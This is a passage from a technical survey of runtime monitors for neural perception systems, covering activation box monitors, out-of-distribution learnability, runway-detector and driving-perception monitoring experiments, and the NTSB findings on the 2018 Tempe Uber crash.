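Slight changes in lighting can push an activation just outside its bounds. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) calculates how far to widen the bounds instead of using a chosen percentage. For each training image, the method computes the range each neuron could take if every input value changed by up to Δ, and the box must contain all these ranges. For a neuron that computes 2x₁ − x₂, the input (0.5, 0.3) gives 0.7, and with Δ = 0.05 the range is 0.55 to 0.85. An image within Δ of any training image then provably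 cannot trigger an alarm. For on/off patterns, the monitor accepts either 0 or 1 for a neuron whose range includes the switching point.

Cheng tested this on a small race track in a laboratory, with a network that produces waypoints. An alarm counted as correct if conditions were outside the ODD, such as darkness, a construction site or ice on the track. The robust version cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images and detected about as many exits from the ODD as before, but the paper does not give the miss rate. At 10 images a second, there would be one false alarm every 80 seconds on average instead of every 16. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever raised an alarm.

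Gaussian variants replace the recorded extremes with a mean and a standard deviation for each neuron. If a neuron's activations follow a bell curve, about 99.7% of them lie within three standard deviations of the mean. Raising an alarm whenever any neuron in a layer leaves that range would be too strict, because with 84 independent neurons, about 22% of ordinary images would trigger it. A method by Hashemi and colleagues, which the 2023 tutorial describes, therefore raises an alarm only if more than a set number of neurons are outside their ranges. If it tolerates two, only about 0.2% of ordinary images would trigger an alarm.

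Separate ranges also miss unusual combinations. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how neurons vary together, using their means μ and the matrix Σ of their variances and covariances:

d² = (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)

For example, two neurons might each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The vectors (2, 2) and (2, −2) both pass the separate check on each neuron. Their Mahalanobis distances from the mean are about 2.1 and 8.9, so only the second is suspicious.

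The tutorial criticizes the bell-curve assumption as arbitrary and recommends Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. The inequality guarantees only that at least 89% of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean. Raising that guarantee to 99.7% requires a range of more than 18 standard deviations on either side, which would catch very little.

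### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent box monitors produce a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) count the bounds an image violates in its best-fitting box. They use several layers and summarize each with figures such as the share of positions where a feature is active. The reference event is an image from a different collection.

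Adding more bounds doesn't always improve a monitor. On a classifier for 100 kinds of object, adding two earlier layers raised the AUC from 0.835 to 0.880 for very different images, such as digits and textures, but lowered it from 0.796 to 0.775 for similar photographs of other objects. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) adapts boxes to language models. It enlarges them until the monitor accepts 95% of the questions in a calibration set, which sets the false-alarm rate at 5% on such questions. Dario and colleagues worked with images of runways.

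Object detectors mark each object in an image with a rectangle and a label, so a monitor has to check every object separately. Lee, Park and Kang (2026) use the activations inside each rectangle to compute a Mahalanobis distance in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*. Small objects and objects cut off by the image border score differently from large, complete ones, so the monitor compares each object only with known reference objects of similar size and border contact. With 999 reference objects in a group and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, it raises an alarm if at most 48 of them fit the training data at least as badly as the new object.

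This bounds the false-alarm rate in every group, without assuming a bell curve, if the new object and the reference objects are statistically interchangeable. Lee and colleagues warn that this condition may not hold when the reference objects come from the detector's own training images. For a detector trained on road scenes, the monitor's AUC was 0.951 and 0.975 on two collections of unfamiliar objects. In one example, the detector labelled a giraffe as a horse with 96% confidence, and the monitor ranked it in the lowest 0.2% of comparable objects.

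But if the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no rectangle to check. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) addresses this more dangerous error for a detector that uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The monitor is a small network trained on labelled failures. Its inputs are summary statistics of the detector's activations over several successive scans, and it does not use recorded bounds. The reference event is at least one missed road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car.

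The AUC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that reads single scans. Lee and colleagues' higher figures are not comparable because they concern unfamiliar objects, not missed ones. To catch 95% of the scans with a missed road user, the monitor must raise an alarm on 75.9% of the scans without one (81.8% for the single-scan version). Since 15.25% of the 6,019 test scans contained a miss, only about 18% of the monitor's alarms would be correct at this threshold, hardly more than if it raised an alarm on every scan. At a threshold that catches half of the scans with a miss, it still raises false alarms on 23.9% of the scans without one. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight additional signal, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

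### What ordinary images can't teach a monitor

Apart from the lidar monitor, these methods learn mainly from ordinary images but must recognize kinds of image that nobody collected. Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask when this is possible in principle. They call the task learnable if some algorithm, given enough ordinary examples, comes arbitrarily close to the best detector available to it. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of ordinary and unfamiliar distributions in a stated class.

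This is impossible in general if the two distributions can overlap. Suppose an activation is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for ordinary images and between 0.5 and 1.5 for unfamiliar ones. If unfamiliar images are rare, the best rule is to raise an alarm above 1, which misses half of them but causes no false alarms. If most images are unfamiliar, the best rule is to raise an alarm above 0.5, which misses none but causes false alarms on half of the ordinary images. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can choose the right rule in both.

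*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) uses a general form of this argument. In a learnable problem, the following equation must hold:

inf R = (1 − π) inf R_in + π inf R_out

Here π is the share of unfamiliar inputs, R is a detector's overall error rate, and R_in and R_out are its error rates on ordinary and unfamiliar inputs. The symbol inf is the lowest value the available detectors can approach. In the example with π = 0.5, the left side is 0.25. The right side is 0 because a detector that never raises an alarm makes no errors on ordinary images, and a detector that always raises an alarm makes no errors on unfamiliar images.

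Even without overlap, the task may not be learnable. For a finite set of possible inputs and a single ordinary class, it is learnable if and only if the available detectors include every possible detector, except possibly the one that always raises an alarm. A monitor with a single box does not meet this condition because it cannot accept activations near 0 and near 1 while rejecting 0.5. Fang and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no family of detectors of limited complexity makes the task learnable when there are infinitely many possible inputs.

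These limits don't affect the monitor in the Audi proof, because the recorded bounds define its reference event. They apply when engineers want the same alarm to mean "unlike anything the network was trained for".

Detecting unfamiliar inputs can become learnable again if engineers restrict what may occur. They can allow only a finite number of ordinary distributions, or require every kind of ordinary input to occur with at least some minimum density, so that a large enough sample covers them all. Some available detector must also handle ordinary and unfamiliar inputs together about as well as the best detectors handle each separately. The density condition is doubtful on the road because some ordinary scenes are extremely rare.

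Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition instead. The theory above is uniform, meaning that one sample size must suffice for all the distributions considered. If the required number of examples may vary with the distribution, several of the negative results become positive. The engineer then knows that enough images would make the monitor reliable, but may not know beforehand how many that is.

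## Three kinds of monitor on a runway detector

A monitor can check a network's activations, the image before the network processes it, or the situation in which the camera took the image. Dario and colleagues tried all three kinds on one task, finding the runway in images from a landing aircraft. A later stage of such a system calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears. The researchers scored every monitor on the same images and against the same reference event, a wrong model output, so the rates are directly comparable.

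They sort monitors into three kinds:

- An ODD monitor checks the stated operating conditions, usually by applying fixed rules to sensor readings.
- An out-of-distribution monitor compares the input with the training data. It uses only the input and any data recorded with it.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs of an error in the network's activations or outputs.

Most published out-of-distribution detectors, including box monitors, read the network's activations, so Dario and colleagues count them as out-of-model-scope monitors despite their name. An unusual activation can come from an unusual image or from the network's error on an ordinary one, and the activation alone isn't enough to tell which. The same group includes monitors that use the network's reported confidence or check its outputs for consistency, for example whether a detected object suddenly disappears.

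### The detector and its landing cone

The detector is YOLOv5-n, a small object detector that draws a rectangle around each runway it finds. The images come from LARD, a public collection of runway views, mostly generated with Google Earth. The ODD has four conditions: the runway has distinctive markings, it is fully visible, it is daytime with clear weather, and the aircraft is inside the landing cone of exactly one runway.

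The cone limits six quantities. The aircraft must be 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) from the runway, within 4 degrees of the centreline, and on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. Its roll and yaw must stay within 10 degrees, and its nose must point 0 to 8 degrees down. The ODD follows *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), which describes how to translate conditions on a whole system into image properties that engineers can verify.

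Cappi and colleagues used LARD as their example, but only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images (64%) lay inside the cone. Dario and colleagues removed the rest, trained the detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways, and kept 1,458 images of five other runways for validation.

Engineers can also draw the boundary differently for the same task. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) criticise some landing scenarios in the original collection as unrealistic and define a new cone. An aircraft 5 km out with a roll of 20 degrees is outside the cone of Dario and colleagues but within the roll limits of the new one. An aircraft 3.5 degrees off the centreline is within the old lateral limit but outside the new one.

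### How the team set the thresholds

The ODD monitor compares the position and attitude recorded for each image with the limits of the cone, which describe a realistic landing. A real aircraft would get these values from satellite navigation and inertial sensors. The monitor doesn't check the weather because LARD has no weather data.

The out-of-distribution monitor follows a method from Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. It computes four numbers for each image, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

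1. Brightness is the average grey level.
2. Saturation is the average intensity of the colours.
3. Entropy is −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), divided by its maximum of 8, where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey level i. Low contrast gives low entropy.
4. Edge amount is the share of pixels at which the grey level changes sharply.

For each number, Dario and colleagues fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to its values in the training images. They then cut off the extremes, using 1% as an example threshold. The monitor raises an alarm if any number falls outside its range.

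Torens and colleagues had tested these numbers on a drone that looks for people on a landing pad. For one flight, they covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape. The edge amount stayed at or below 0.01 on that flight and at or above 0.1 on the others, while the other three numbers barely changed.

The out-of-model-scope monitor is a box monitor that checks the activations in the last layer before the output for each reported runway. Its bounds come only from the detector's correct detections on the training images. In 54 tests with image classifiers, Guérin and colleagues had found that leaving out the training images the classifier got wrong raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%.

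The monitors run in series. The ODD and out-of-distribution monitors can reject an image before the detector runs, and the out-of-model-scope monitor then checks the detector's output.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

An image counts as wrong if the detector misses the runway or reports one that isn't there. A reported rectangle matches the true one only if their overlap is at least 70% of the area they cover together. A rectangle of the right size shifted sideways by 15% of its width passes (0.85/1.15 = 74%), but one shifted by 20% fails (0.8/1.2 = 67%).

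The three measures come from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, a paper by the same four researchers as *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. In their general form, the measures compare a system's future safety and mission progress with and without the monitor. For single images they reduce to three shares of all images:

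- Safety gain (SG) is the share that the detector gets wrong and the monitor rejects.
- Residual hazard (RH) is the share that the detector gets wrong and the monitor accepts.
- Availability cost (AC) is the share that the detector gets right and the monitor rejects.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's error rate, so the usual rates follow by division:

miss rate = RH / (SG + RH)

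false-alarm rate = AC / (1 − SG − RH)

The test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, and some of the images were taken from outside the cone. Without a monitor, the detector is wrong on 20.2% of the images. (Its reported recall of 0.781 would imply at least 21.9%, since every image shows one runway. The paper doesn't explain the difference.) With all three monitors, the residual hazard is 0.105 and the availability cost is 0.311. The monitors therefore miss about 52% of wrong outputs (0.105/0.202) and raise false alarms on about 39% of correct ones (0.311/0.798).

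| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 77% | 20% |
| Out-of-distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 80% | 19% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 80% | 8% |
| ODD + out-of-distribution | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 63% | 34% |
| ODD + out-of-model-scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 63% | 25% |
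| Out-of-distribution + out-of-model-scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 65% | 25% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 52% | 39% |

The three monitors together reject 40.8% of the images and catch 48% of the errors, whereas rejecting the same share at random would catch about 41%. Only the out-of-model-scope monitor clearly beats random rejection, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting 10.6% of the images. The ODD monitor rejects 20.5% of the images to catch 23% of the errors, and the out-of-distribution monitor rejects 19.1% to catch 20%, so neither does much better than chance. The detector is still wrong on 17.7% of the images that pass all three monitors.

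Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence that each monitor targets a different kind of error, since three monitors with unrelated alarms and the same individual catch rates would together catch about 51% of the errors. Dario and colleagues also conclude that the monitors reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

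The out-of-distribution monitor's 19.1% rejection rate is also higher than expected from its thresholds. If the fitted curves were accurate, cutting 1% from each end of all four ranges would reject at most 8% of the training images. The test images probably look different from the training images because they show other runways, and 22 runways are a small sample of the world's airports.

### Fog, blur and noise

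In a second experiment, the team corrupted the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. The recorded positions stayed the same, so the ODD monitor couldn't detect the change. The table shows some of the results, with rates calculated from the paper's figures.

| Images | Detector wrong | Out-of-distribution monitor: misses | Out-of-distribution monitor: false alarms | Out-of-model-scope monitor: misses | Out-of-model-scope monitor: false alarms |
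|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.2% | 80% | 19% | 80% | 8% |
| Light fog | 24.2% | 63% | 41% | 79% | 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 4% | 94% | 73% | 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 85% | 22% | 84% | 18% |
| Strong brightness change | 60.5% | 0% | 100% | 66% | 25% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 0% | 100% | 94% | 46% |

In heavy fog, the out-of-distribution monitor catches nearly every error, but it also rejects about 1,470 of the roughly 1,560 images that the detector handles correctly. Under the strong brightness change and heavy noise, it rejects every image, which avoids all errors but doesn't distinguish wrong outputs from right ones.

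The monitor fails in the opposite way on medium frosted blur. The detector's error rate nearly doubles, but the monitor rejects 19.4% of the images, almost the same share as without the blur. The blur evidently leaves the four numbers within their usual ranges.

The out-of-model-scope monitor misses most errors under every corruption. Dario and colleagues explain that the monitor depends on the detector's own processing, which the corruption also disturbs. It may also miss errors because it reads activations only for reported runways, so it has nothing to check when the detector finds none.

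### Should a monitor predict errors?

Guérin and colleagues argue that results like those in fog show why out-of-distribution detection is the wrong target. They say a monitor should stop wrong outputs before they reach the rest of the system, and that detecting unusual inputs is only a proxy for this. Their simulated perfect detector showed that the proxy can miss errors and reject correct outputs. They also argue that in a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, even ordinary test images almost never lie between the training images, so only the training images themselves are unambiguously in distribution. Researchers who have labelled test data can count the errors instead.

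They also found that which monitor looks best depends on the reference event. They compared six monitors across 54 combinations of data and network, both on detecting unusual images and on detecting errors. A box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out in the same way on unusual images.

A monitor that reads the network's activations may still fail to predict its errors. In their evaluation paper, Guerin and colleagues tested two monitors on an image classifier, using test images with altered brightness. One used the classifier's activations. It caught 23% of the errors and rejected 23% of the correct outputs, which is no better than chance. The other had no access to the classifier and used a separate network trained only to compress and reconstruct images. It caught 57% of the errors and rejected 45% of the correct outputs, so it distinguished errors from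 correct outputs somewhat better.

The reply to Guérin and colleagues is that an input monitor checks a precondition and doesn't need to predict errors. Dario and colleagues call the rejections in fog precautionary and consider them acceptable because such images are rare. Torens and colleagues quote guidance in which EASA, the European aviation safety agency, asks for a check that inputs stay within the boundaries "in which the AI/ML constituent performance is guaranteed". The water tank's control check likewise rejects any flow outside the proved range, even if the tank would not have overflowed.

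The runway detector's stated ODD excludes fog, so if the reference event is an exit from the ODD, every alarm in heavy fog is correct. The out-of-distribution monitor then misses only 5% of the foggy images, and the alarms that gave it a false-alarm rate of 94% count as correct.

This reply is valid only if somebody has shown that the network works inside the boundary, and nobody has shown that for the runway detector. The detector is wrong on 19.6% of the images that pass the ODD monitor and on 22.4% of those that don't. Adding the out-of-distribution monitor leaves an error rate of 19.5%. The two input monitors enforce a precondition, but no useful guarantee follows from it.

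The drone's ODD was more informative. Torens and colleagues limited it to heights of 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. Across all flights, 74% of the reported people were real and the detector found 51% of those present. Inside the limits, these figures rose to 96% and 87%. The difference is partly because some test flights went far outside the limits, for example with the camera tilted by 45 degrees.

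Inputs just outside the ODD may differ little from those just inside it. Bougacha and colleagues trained a runway detector only on runways whose cone contained the aircraft, then tested it on 8,178 runways where the aircraft was just outside the cone. It still found 4,632 of them. A second detector, whose training also included such borderline cases, found 7,808. An ODD monitor would reject all 8,178 cases, whichever detector was used.

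A monitor can also look for the precondition inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* breaks a runway network's activations into 512 learned features. Features that behave the same way across four image sources count as content, such as runway edges, and the rest as style, such as haze or colour. The monitor uses 34 of the features, most of them content, to judge whether the network has found enough of what the task requires. On an artificial test set, it detected the absence of such features with an AUC of 0.96. This figure doesn't show how many wrong runway positions the monitor would catch.

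### Simple monitors, synthetic images and single frames

Dario and colleagues deliberately chose simple monitors, and better ones might change the ranking of the three kinds. One of them tests the four image numbers one at a time, so an unusual combination can pass. Torens and colleagues also describe a joint test based on the Mahalanobis distance. Dario and colleagues report only one setting per monitor, so their experiment doesn't show how many more errors would get through if engineers loosened the thresholds to reduce false alarms.

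All the test images are synthetic. LARD includes footage of real landings, but the team left it out because the detector was trained only on synthetic images. Bougacha and colleagues found that a detector trained on images from one flight simulator, X-Plane, did well on those images and poorly on images from four other sources. Training on Google Earth images alone transferred better, but none of these tests used images from a real camera. The recorded positions also lack the sensor errors that would cause some wrong verdicts near the edge of the cone.

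Finally, the experiment evaluates each image separately, although a landing produces a long series of similar ones. The evaluation paper by Guerin and colleagues shows how much this can matter. In a driving simulator, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the monitor stops the car if the image has too little contrast or the detections are inconsistent. Over 53 runs with various image faults, the monitor missed 24% of the detector's errors and raised false alarms on 9% of the correct frames, counted frame by frame. But it prevented only half of the accidents, and it reduced the time the car was moving by 80% because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

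A false alarm can itself also be dangerous. The same paper examines a drone that has to make an emergency landing in a city. If the monitor rejects every landing site, including the good ones, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. Dario and colleagues' measures would count rejecting a good site only as lost availability.

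## Checking a driving system's perception outputs against one another

The runway monitors checked one detector using its flight data, images and activations. A self-driving car usually has several sensors pointed at the same road, so their outputs can also be checked against one another. If the lidar output shows a pedestrian 20 m ahead and the camera output shows an empty lane, at least one of them is wrong, and the car can detect this without ground truth.

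As with the satellite receiver on the taxiing aircraft, a contradiction between two sources doesn't show which one is wrong. In *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020) ask how many sources and tests a system needs to identify the faulty one. They adapt a 1960s theory about computer processors that test one another.

### Two sources and three

Suppose a lidar detector, a camera detector and a radar detector each list the obstacles ahead, and a separate consistency test compares each pair of lists. A test passes if both lists are right and fails if only one is wrong. If both are wrong, it may pass or fail.

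With only the lidar and the camera there is one test, and it fails whichever of the two is wrong. Adding the radar gives three tests, and every single fault then produces a different pattern:

| What is wrong | Lidar–camera | Camera–radar | Lidar–radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Lidar | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Camera | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Radar | Pass | Fail | Fail |
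| Lidar and camera, in different ways | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Lidar and camera, in the same way | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The pattern of results from comparing the sources is called the syndrome. If at most one source is wrong, the syndrome identifies it. But if the lidar and the camera both miss the same pedestrian, the syndrome is the same as if only the radar were faulty. A monitor that assumes a single fault then reports the radar as faulty, even though it was the only sensor that was correct.

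### How many faults the tests can identify

Antonante and colleagues represent the tests as a diagnostic graph, in which each module is a point and an arrow from one module to another means that the first tests the second. A working module gives correct verdicts, while a faulty one may give any verdict. The graph is t-diagnosable if the syndrome always identifies all the faulty modules, provided there are no more than t of them. For n modules, this is true exactly when three conditions hold:

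1. n ≥ 2t + 1, so working modules are in the majority.
2. At least t other modules test each module.
3. For every p from 0 to t − 1, every group of n − 2t + p modules tests more than p modules outside the group.

Two modules fail the first condition even for t = 1. Three modules that all test one another meet all three conditions for t = 1, but identifying two faults takes at least five modules.

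Five modules are not enough if they perform too few tests. In an example from the 2020 paper, each of five processors tests the next one in a ring. Each processor has only one tester, so the second condition limits t to 1. Suppose processor 5 reports that processor 1 is faulty, and all the other tests pass. Processor 1 may be the only faulty one, but processor 2 may be faulty too. The syndrome would be the same if processor 1 wrongly passed processor 2 and processor 2 passed processor 3.

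The paper also analyses a system of 11 modules that works out a car's position from GPS, a map, lidar, cameras and motion sensors. At least two modules test each module, but one group of eight modules tests only one of the remaining three. This violates the third condition for t = 2, so at any one instant the tests can identify only one fault.

Comparing outputs across time can raise the number of faults the tests can identify. Three of the modules produce data 100 times a second, and at one instant their tests can identify one fault. Over three successive instants, with tests between them, the graph has nine points, one for each module at each instant, and is 3-diagnosable, meaning that up to three faults can be identified. A module that stays wrong for all three instants counts as three faults, so the tests are guaranteed to identify one such module but not two.

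### A diagnostic graph for a simulated car

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, applied the method to Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, in a driving simulator. They built and used the graph as follows:

1. List the modules. There are three detectors, for lidar, camera and radar, and a fusion module that merges their reports.
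2. List the possible failures. Each module's list of obstacles can have a misdetection (an obstacle that is missing or doesn't exist), a misposition (an error of more than 2.5 m) or a misclassification. With one further failure for each module itself, this makes 16.
3. Add the tests. Each of the six pairs of lists gets one test for each type of error, 18 in all. The misdetection test compares the number of obstacles in the area that both sensors cover. The other two tests match nearby obstacles and compare their positions and classes.
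4. Add known relations. For example, if an output is wrong, the module that produced it has failed.
5. Run the tests every 0.3 seconds and infer the failures from the syndrome.

Comparing only the number of obstacles can overlook misdetections. If the lidar misses a cyclist and the camera misses a pedestrian, each list may contain one obstacle, so the misdetection test passes. The position test then compares the cyclist with the pedestrian, and the monitor may report a misposition.

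The simplest inference method looks for the smallest set of failures that explains every failed test. Let f_i be 1 if failure i is present and 0 if it isn't:

minimise Σ f_i, subject to Σ f_i ≥ 1 over the failures that each failed test covers

In the camera row of the table above, a camera fault alone explains both failed tests. Explaining them without a camera fault would require faults in both the lidar and the radar. This method ignores the tests that passed, because a pass may be unreliable.

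A second method, called a factor graph, uses probabilities learned from labelled runs. For each failure i, a test has a probability d_i of detecting it if it is present and a probability a_i of a false alarm if it is absent. The test then passes with this probability:

Pr(pass) = Π (1 − d_i) over present failures × Π (1 − a_i) over absent failures

For example, let d be 0.9 and a be 0.02 for both the lidar and the camera. The test comparing their outputs fails 4% of the time if both are right, 90% if one is wrong, and 99% if both are wrong. The monitor chooses the most probable combination of failures given all the results, so it can treat an isolated failed test as a false alarm. The formula makes a failed test most likely when both outputs are wrong, but if both detectors miss the same obstacle, the test will pass.

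The team also trained several neural networks to infer the failures and compared all the methods with two baselines. One marks every output involved in a failed test as faulty. The other ranks the sources by reliability (radar, fusion, lidar, camera) and marks only the output from the lower-ranked source as faulty.

### Identification and detection results

The team used ten traffic scenarios in varying light and weather, including an overturned truck and a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck. The simulator supplied the ground truth. The table gives accuracy on 165 rounds of tests from these scenarios. Detection means determining whether any failure is present, in the outputs or in the modules, and identification means determining whether each of the 16 failures is present.

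| Method | Identification | Detection, outputs | Detection, modules | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 88.5% | 64.8% | 0.8 ms |
| Smallest set of failures | 91.1% | 89.1% | 89.1% | 3.3 ms |
| Best neural network | 92.8% | 89.1% | 64.2% | 0.6 ms |
| Baseline: blame the less reliable source | 92.4% | 89.1% | 89.1% | 0.1 ms |
| Baseline: blame every source | 84.8% | 89.1% | 89.1% | 0.1 ms |

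The factor graph is best at identifying failures, but only slightly better than the reliability ranking. It makes about 1.1 mistakes per round of 16 judgements, and the ranking makes about 1.2. Accuracy also counts as correct every absent failure that a monitor doesn't report. The factor graph found only 67% of the failures that were present, and 85% of those it reported were real.

Raising an alarm whenever any test fails is enough to detect faults. The factor graph does worse at detection because it sometimes infers that there is no fault even though a test failed. The benefit of inference is therefore that it locates faults, which helps a car choose its response and engineers decide what to repair.

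Adding a second round of tests and comparing the two rounds improved the factor graph's identification only slightly, to 93.6%, and raised its running time to 2.5 ms. For the smallest-set method, identification fell to 89.3%, but detection rose to 93.3%.

The theory guarantees correct identification of up to five simultaneous failures in this graph if every test fails whenever something it covers is wrong. If a test may pass only when everything it covers is wrong, the number falls to three. If a test may pass whenever anything it covers is wrong, the number falls to zero. The smallest-set method in the experiments relied on this weakest assumption, so the theory doesn't guarantee its results.

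Antonante and colleagues also bound the expected number of mistakes per round. With probability at least 1 − δ, it exceeds the average over m samples by at most N√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), where N is the number of possible failures. For 16 failures, 165 samples and 95% confidence, this margin is about 1.7 mistakes. The bound requires independent samples, but rounds 0.3 seconds apart on the same drive are not independent.

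In another scenario not in the training data, a deer crossed a straight road. The radar detected the deer and the camera did not, so the test comparing their outputs failed and the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. At 8.4 m/s, the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop, but the monitor only reports faults and doesn't operate the brakes. The deer then left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The lidar and the camera both missed it, so their outputs agreed and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again.

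The team repeated this scenario ten times in different light and weather. The alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms. But every run contained a deer that some detector missed, so these runs provide little evidence about false alarms on an uneventful drive.

### Objects that vanish or change class

A single sensor can also contradict itself from one moment to the next. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, express such checks as short programs that read a model's inputs and outputs and return a score for how serious a suspected error is. Their rule for flickering objects can be written as follows. Let s_i(t) be 1 if the detector reports object i at time t, and 0 otherwise:

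in any period of T seconds, s_i changes at most once

An object may therefore enter or leave the picture, but it must not vanish and reappear within T seconds. A similar rule requires an object's class to stay the same from frame to frame.

To apply these rules, the monitor has to match detections that belong to the same object. Kang and colleagues give each new box in a video an identifier and carry that identifier forward from frame to frame. If this matching fails, the monitor may raise an alarm even though the detector was right.

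For each rule, 50 randomly chosen alarms were inspected, and an alarm counted as correct if the model's output was wrong. The rule for objects that briefly vanish was correct in 96% of cases, and the rule for objects that briefly appear in 88%. The false alarms came from errors in the matching. A rule that compares lidar and camera detections was correct in 98% of cases. Some of the detector's errors were among the 6% of detections with the highest confidence, so a monitor that flags only low-confidence detections would have missed them.

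These percentages show how many alarms were correct, but not how many errors the rules missed, because Kang and colleagues inspected only the outputs that triggered an alarm. The rules also need frequent images, so the team didn't use the flicker rule on its driving dataset, which had only two frames a second.

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes a monitor generated automatically from a rule in signal temporal logic, which expresses conditions on measured values over time. For any object that the detector classifies as a pedestrian within 30 m in front of the car, the rule requires the detector's confidence to be above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In one simulated run, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian, and the confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. Three low frames break the rule if the monitor checks fewer than 30 frames at a time.

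In 100 ordinary simulated runs, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed the safety requirement in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In the other two, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so the rule for pedestrians didn't apply. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled a statue. A car can't check this rule on the road because it refers to the ground truth.

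All these rules require a system that lists objects. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, write rules about embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a pretrained network computes from an image, and similar scenes usually have similar embeddings. An engineer supplies reference images of a situation, such as a robot gripper that isn't holding an object. The monitor then measures the distance from the current embedding z_t to the nearest reference embedding z_g:

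□(min_g ‖z_t − z_g‖ ≤ ε)

In their example, ε is 0.409 and the distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The fourth distance breaks the rule because the gripper has grasped the object. Kapoor and colleagues set such thresholds from a separate set of examples. They report close agreement with the true state in tests with robot arms, but note that nearby embeddings don't always have the same meaning. A network that gives statues and standing pedestrians similar embeddings would still confuse the two.

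### Limits from physics

A perception output can also be impossible in itself. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian at position x(t), and Δ seconds later at x(t + Δ). If pedestrians move no faster than v and each reported position is off by at most e, the positions must satisfy this condition:

‖x(t + Δ) − x(t)‖ ≤ vΔ + 2e

If a pedestrian moves at no more than 10 m/s, images are 0.1 seconds apart and each reported position is off by at most 0.3 m, the reported position can move by at most 1.6 m between images. A jump of 5 m means that at least one of the positions is wrong by more than 0.3 m, or that the system has mistaken two different people for the same person. But a detector that places every pedestrian 5 m too far away passes this test, because the error cancels out when the monitor subtracts the two positions.

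Bounds on size and location work the same way. A monitor can reject a detected pedestrian 4 m tall or, in an example from Antonante and colleagues' 2020 paper, a GPS position that the map shows to be in water. They also suggest checking acceleration readings against the car's limited braking power. Kang and colleagues raise an alarm if three vehicle boxes overlap heavily, since vehicles can't occupy the same space. All 50 of the alarms they inspected for this rule were correct.

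Many of these limits depend on the object's class. A speed of 20 m/s is impossible for a pedestrian but ordinary for a car, so a wrong label can make the monitor apply the wrong limit.

### The changing labels in the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

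According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the Uber car's radar detected the pedestrian roughly six seconds before the impact, and its lidar detected her soon afterwards. The software could label someone a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. For the next five seconds, it alternated between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. When it labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle, it assumed she was travelling along the neighbouring lane in the same direction as the car.

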